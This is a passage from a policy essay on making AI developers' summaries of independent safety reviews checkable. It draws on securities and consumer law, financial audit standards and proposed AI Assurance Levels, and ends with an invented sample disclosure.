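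In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), which concerned documents for a share offering, the Supreme Court explained that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis. Its example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe our safeguards are effective, based on external testing" could mislead investors if the testing lasted only an afternoon. These rules matter more to AI developers now that Anthropic and OpenAI have filed to sell shares to the public.

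Consumer law covers more cases because it does not require proof of intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and it judges a claim by its overall impression, so a claim can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is accurate. The FTC has also acted against an assessor, TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe of telling the public that it rechecked the sites every year when it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. An AI company that advertised a "continuous independent review" after the review had lapsed would face a similar risk.

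### The demands and guidance of 2026

Officials used their general powers on the leading AI developers well before the new AI laws had produced any known cases. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI. According to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), New York's subpoena demanded documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, deep-learning models and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

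The states' request covers much more than any summary OpenAI has published, and they did not need a special AI law to make it. But it focuses on harm to consumers, so it may produce little about catastrophic risk or the dismissal of safety researchers.

Through its inquiry, the FTC can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's public claims about safety with their internal records, which hardly anyone outside the companies has been able to do. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending both companies subpoenas, which reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The subpoenas show what the agency wants to know, but they aren't evidence that either company did anything wrong.

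Officials can also get evidence from outside the company. Ruberry (2026) noted in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that by early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity linked to its models. Each of those organisations may have its own logs. An investigator who collected them could check OpenAI's account against evidence that OpenAI had not selected. METR and Redwood largely lacked that option.

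The Justice Department's memorandum of December 3 concerns whether such evidence will exist. The Department of Justice (2026) announced it as guidance for evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's new official term for AI. The earlier statutory definition of AI still applies, so the guidance also covers much ordinary business software.

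Robinson reports that prosecutors should ask whether independent staff could reconstruct what an AI agent did across several systems and outside suppliers, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. If a company chose a service that stores no prompts or outputs, they should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. They should also look past formal permissions, since telling a system to "follow the law" does not show that a company's controls work.

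Asking a company to reconstruct an incident also helps prosecutors test a finding the company commissioned, because a company that cannot do so could not have given a hired assessor a full account either. If a summary reports that reviewers found no misuse, a prosecutor can ask what logs existed for them to search.

The memo influences companies indirectly. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI. Poor records become a problem only when prosecutors are already investigating a possible crime and deciding how to treat the company. Under the memo, weak controls do not usually prove criminal intent, and misconduct alone does not prove that a compliance programme failed. *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials also highlighted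 independent testing. That may lead companies to commission more of it, and prosecutors will then have to judge whether it was serious.

### Staff, skill and secrecy

Legal powers are of little use without staff to exercise them. In September 2026, little more than three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general created a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Large developers will pay the costs of administering the Act, so money may be less of an obstacle than recruitment, because the office needs the same scarce specialists as evaluators and developers, and developers can pay them more.

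A regulator without enough expertise may not know what to request or may misread what it receives. When city officials and the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies, the auditors found at least 17 times as many possible violations. An AI regulator would have a harder job, since even the specialists who reviewed the Hugging Face incident struggled to understand the transcripts. An agency that obtained the same files without their skills might still rely on the company's summary. The EU's power to appoint outside experts is one remedy, provided the experts do not depend on the developer for work.

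Confidentiality makes companies more willing to hand over sensitive material, but it also leaves officials unaware of what other officials have learned. A state that receives a worrying incident report may not know that another state has received a similar one. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. The RAISE Act already lets New York's office pass incident reports to other government bodies. But sharing them more widely would give attackers more places to steal them from.

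Officials usually make their findings public only if they bring a case, reach a settlement or publish a report. An agency that reads a company's full files and takes no action may have found nothing wrong, found something troubling but legal, or lacked the staff to continue. Unless the agency explains its decision, the end of an inquiry is another null finding whose scope and methods outsiders cannot see, though companies sometimes cite it as proof that they did nothing wrong.

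## Short disclosures that can be checked

A company that won't publish a full report can still publish a short, credible statement. For example, investors reading a public company's accounts rely on the auditor's opinion, which is about a page long. In the United States, a regulator sets most of its wording.

### The audit opinion

The regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the standard for that page in *AS 3101*. An auditor satisfied with the accounts must write that they "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under a named set of accounting rules. The auditor must also list the statements it audited and the period they cover, sign and date the opinion, and give the year it began auditing the company.

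Auditors who are satisfied with a company's accounts all write nearly the same opinion, so readers can easily notice any departure. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor with a limited objection gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" the matter in dispute. An auditor who thinks the accounts as a whole are wrong gives an adverse opinion, and one who could not gather enough evidence declines to give an opinion.

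The PCAOB (2017) kept this pass-or-fail form when it revised the opinion, but added critical audit matters, which concern important parts of the accounts and required especially difficult judgement. The auditor has to explain why each matter was difficult and how they dealt with it, or state that there were none. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review could similarly have explained, without naming a witness, what standard the lawyers used to decide whether Sam Altman's conduct "mandated" removal.

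Auditors also check claims that have nothing to do with accounts, and *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out two levels of assurance for this work. For reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states that the company's claim is sound. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, often relying more on questions to staff and less on their own tests, and states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

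A limited assurance conclusion is a kind of null finding, but the IAASB doesn't let an assessor publish that conclusion by itself. The report must also summarise the work and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. If the assessor could not get enough evidence, it must qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. An assessor asked whether anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm civilians would probably have had to do one of these under this rule, because Microsoft's reviewers could not see how the Israeli military used software on its own servers.

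### A restricted report with a public version

Companies that store or process other firms' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their safeguards in areas such as security and privacy. The more demanding type covers whether the safeguards were well designed and whether they worked over a period. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), this type of report contains a description of the system, a written claim by management, the auditor's opinion, and the auditor's tests with their results. Only readers who know enough about the system, including customers, business partners and regulators, may use it.

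The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants explains in *SOC 3®* that a SOC 3 report covers the same subjects as a SOC 2 report in less detail, so companies can distribute it freely. Withum, an accounting firm, adds in *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance* that an auditor must do the work for a SOC 2 report before producing a SOC 3.

A business customer can compare the two versions, and has a reason to complain if the public one is misleading. Nobody outside OpenAI could make that comparison with the WilmerHale summary, because the firm delivered its findings orally. AI developers could adopt the same arrangement for safety findings. An ordinary SOC 2 report would not be enough, because it covers a company's data and systems, not what a model might do.

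### Why a page is enough for auditors

Three supports outside the text make a short audit opinion believable, and AI has little of any of them.

A short disclosure is easier to check if the audit followed a known standard, because readers can look up what the auditor had to do. Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria for auditing advanced AI that were detailed enough to use. A group of evaluators has since written a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as access and independence. Miles Brundage, whose institute helped to write it, calls it an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*. In June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants* (2026), what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. The following month a network of governments published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), but the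 network works on measuring what models can do, not on investigating companies.

In the United States, investors can also sue an auditor if the accounts it approved for a share offering prove materially false, and the auditor then has to show that it investigated reasonably. AI assessors have no comparable duty to the people who read their findings. But Brundage and colleagues worry that small assessors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. They propose legal protection for good-faith work if the assessor follows accepted practice.

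Finally, the PCAOB inspects the auditors. It reviews a selection of audits at the largest firms every year and at smaller ones at least every three years, and it has to publish the results. It reported that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. At the four largest firms the rate was 20%. The PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte that the accounts in such cases are not necessarily wrong. Inspectors also often choose audits because they look risky. Even so, a signed opinion from a famous firm does not prove that the firm gathered enough evidence for it.

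Inspectors also need oversight. The rate for the four largest firms fell to 8% in 2025, while Flook (2026) reports rates of 34% and 33% for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and that a drop this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The Securities and Exchange Commission had meanwhile replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The post suggests that someone may have removed findings before publication, but describes this as speculation. Penalties against auditors also fell by half in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

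Investors at least have a published failure rate to argue about. No one publishes such a rate for the firms that assess AI companies.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want every AI audit to state how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor does and sees | Example of a conclusion | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
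|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks testing several versions of one system, with some internal documents | In three weeks of tests, no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Possible, with a few early examples |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with deeper access to models, interviews across the company and reruns of some of its tests | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own rules for this release | Early to mid-2026 |
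| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Constant checks that assume deception, including tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

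They guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top levels possibly several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk has been described as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Its eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 were closer to AAL-2 in length and in access to staff and data. But METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so the 2026 work doesn't fit either level neatly.

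If a summary stated the audit's level, readers of a clean result would know whether the auditor had mostly taken the company's word, which almost no summary now discloses, but not whether the auditor was any good. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are only sketches. No official body decides which level an audit has reached, so for now an assessor could claim a higher level than its work deserves.

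### Five ways to make a summary checkable

Several other designs could make a summary more believable. Each mainly reduces the loss of information at one step and leaves losses elsewhere.

| Design | Loss it reduces | Main loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor writes or signs the summary | Summary | Scope |
| The assessor may correct the company in public | Summary, including later retellings | The assessor's judgement, since it may prefer to keep quiet |
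| The company publishes the scope before work starts | Scope | Access |
| A regulator or outside researchers read the full report | Redaction | Access |
| A second assessor checks the first | The assessor's judgement | Scope, if both answer the same question |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish its own summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This takes almost no extra work. If METR had needed to sign OpenAI's paragraph about GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have objected that OpenAI had changed the evidence behind one of its conclusions. The signature is worth less if the company can keep negotiating until it gets wording it likes, so the contract should let the auditor publish its own version when they disagree.

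A signature also can't prevent later exaggeration. A right of correction would have let WilmerHale respond when two of OpenAI's directors overstated its safety finding. Under the IAASB's standard, accountants already have a narrower duty to read the document that contains their report and to act if the company's text is materially inconsistent with the report. An AI assessor's contract could extend this duty to press releases and interviews, and let the assessor say at least "this does not accurately describe our findings", which reveals nothing confidential. An assessor that wants to be invited back may still leave a small distortion uncorrected.

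Publishing the scope in advance resembles preregistration in science, where researchers record their questions and measures of success before they see results. It stops a company from quietly narrowing the question after an awkward discovery. A public list of reviews under way would also show which ones never had their results published. Important questions often emerge during the work, as they did in the Hugging Face review, so the scope has to be open to change, and the company can publish each change with its date and reason. The company can still choose a narrow question at the start, but critics can object while there is time to widen it.

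Some people outside the company already see full reports. The EU's AI Office can demand them, and Anthropic has shown METR unredacted versions of its own risk reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR lists what it had seen, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A list like this is short and shows readers what kind of evidence the opinion is based on. Sharing reports confidentially suits technical evaluations better than legal investigations, because it can put legal privilege at risk.

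Brundage and colleagues also propose that an oversight body have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. That is possible only if the first auditor kept good records. The IAASB requires auditors to keep a file that would let an experienced outsider understand the tests, the evidence and the main judgements. An investigation that ends in an oral briefing may leave no such file. The second auditor should also be free to ask for documents the first never requested, or it may miss what the first one missed.

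### Whether publication discourages review

Under any of these designs, a company that expects to publish more may commission fewer reviews, tell its lawyers to write less down, or hire a gentler assessor. The public would then get longer disclosures, but about less thorough reviews, and problems that a confidential review would have found might go unfixed. This objection is serious because most AI reviews are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as something its members do "where appropriate".

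The best-supported fear is that people will write less. The NFL dropped its written report, and lawyers already advise clients to publish little. But that advice is mainly about lawsuits, and demanding dates, exclusions and an assessor's signature would add little to the risk of being sued.

There is also some evidence about gentler assessors. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The evidence on the number of reviews is only anecdotal. Facebook's move from a full report on Myanmar to a summary on India fits the objection, but the company had other reasons for caution.

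Other cases suggest the opposite. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months after METR's critical review of May 2026, and OpenAI accepted embedded assessors after the unflattering Hugging Face review. But both companies were under intense public pressure, and there would be no public record of a developer that read those reviews and decided never to invite anyone. In financial auditing, PCAOB staff studied the first year of critical audit matters and reported in 2020 that they had found no significant unintended consequences. This is weak evidence about voluntary reviews, because public companies can't respond to a longer audit report by cancelling the audit.

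The risk that companies will avoid publication by not commissioning reviews is a better argument for making review compulsory. A mandate would remove that option, and careful developers would no longer bear a burden that careless ones escape. Brundage and colleagues doubt that customers alone will create enough pressure, since some developers sell little to businesses and others may gain from cutting corners. They also warn that audits will be bad if governments demand more of them than competent auditors can supply. A mandate alone wouldn't stop companies from choosing lenient assessors either, as Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits showed.

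The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems. In September 2026 it released further parts of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). An AI assessor could likewise give a developer a fixed period to repair a weakness before describing it in public. The developer would benefit from a frank review if it acted on the findings, but someone independent would have to judge whether the repair had worked.

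On present evidence, the objection is a good reason to delay the most sensitive findings or keep them confidential, but not to publish only a statement of clearance, because the facts that would help readers most are usually harmless to publish.

### A specimen

Suppose a developer announces, "An independent review found no evidence that anyone has used our model to carry out a cyberattack." The disclosure below could replace that sentence. The developer (Larkfield), the assessor (Tern) and the figures are invented.

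> Tern wrote this summary. Larkfield chose us, paid us $400,000 and has hired us once before. It could remove confidential facts but not change our conclusions. It removed two customers' names, which does not affect the result. We asked whether any business customer used Larkfield's model to attack a computer system between March 1 and August 31, 2026. Larkfield published this question on September 4, before we began. We did not examine the consumer app, which accounts for 40% of use. We searched the company's logs ourselves. They cover only 90% of business use because some customers do not allow storage. Larkfield refused one request, to interview its sales staff. To test our search, a security firm hid 20 simulated attacks in the logs, and we found 17. We found no real attack. This is limited assurance, which is substantially weaker than reasonable assurance. Our hardest decision was whether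 one customer's scan of 300 outside servers was an attack. We decided it was not, after accepting a contract showing that the servers' owner had hired the customer to scan them. Larkfield has commissioned no other review of this question. It has given our full report to its regulator. We may publicly correct anything Larkfield says about our work. Our conclusion does not cover later versions of the model.

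The disclosure reveals no trade secret and gives attackers little help. A law firm could not plant simulated misconduct in a company's files, but it could state how many witnesses refused to speak, what standard it applied, and whether a written report exists.

Readers can also use the figures in place of guesses. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that a business customer carried out an attack at 20%. The logs would contain an attack 90% of the time, and Tern found 85% of the simulated attacks, so the search had about a 77% chance of catching a real one. If a favourable summary is 95% likely when there was no attack, as in the earlier worked example, then seeing one lowers the reader's estimate to about 6%.

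A reader who wants to know about all users must account for the missing consumer app. The search then had only a 46% chance of catching an attack, so its result lowers the reader's estimate from the same 20% to about 12%. The original announcement used the word "anyone", which could lead readers to apply the narrower result to all users.

Real attackers may also hide better than simulated ones. If Tern's search catches only half of the real attacks in the logs, the estimate for business customers rises from 6% to 13%. Tern could help readers choose between those figures by adding a sentence on how the security firm designed its simulations.
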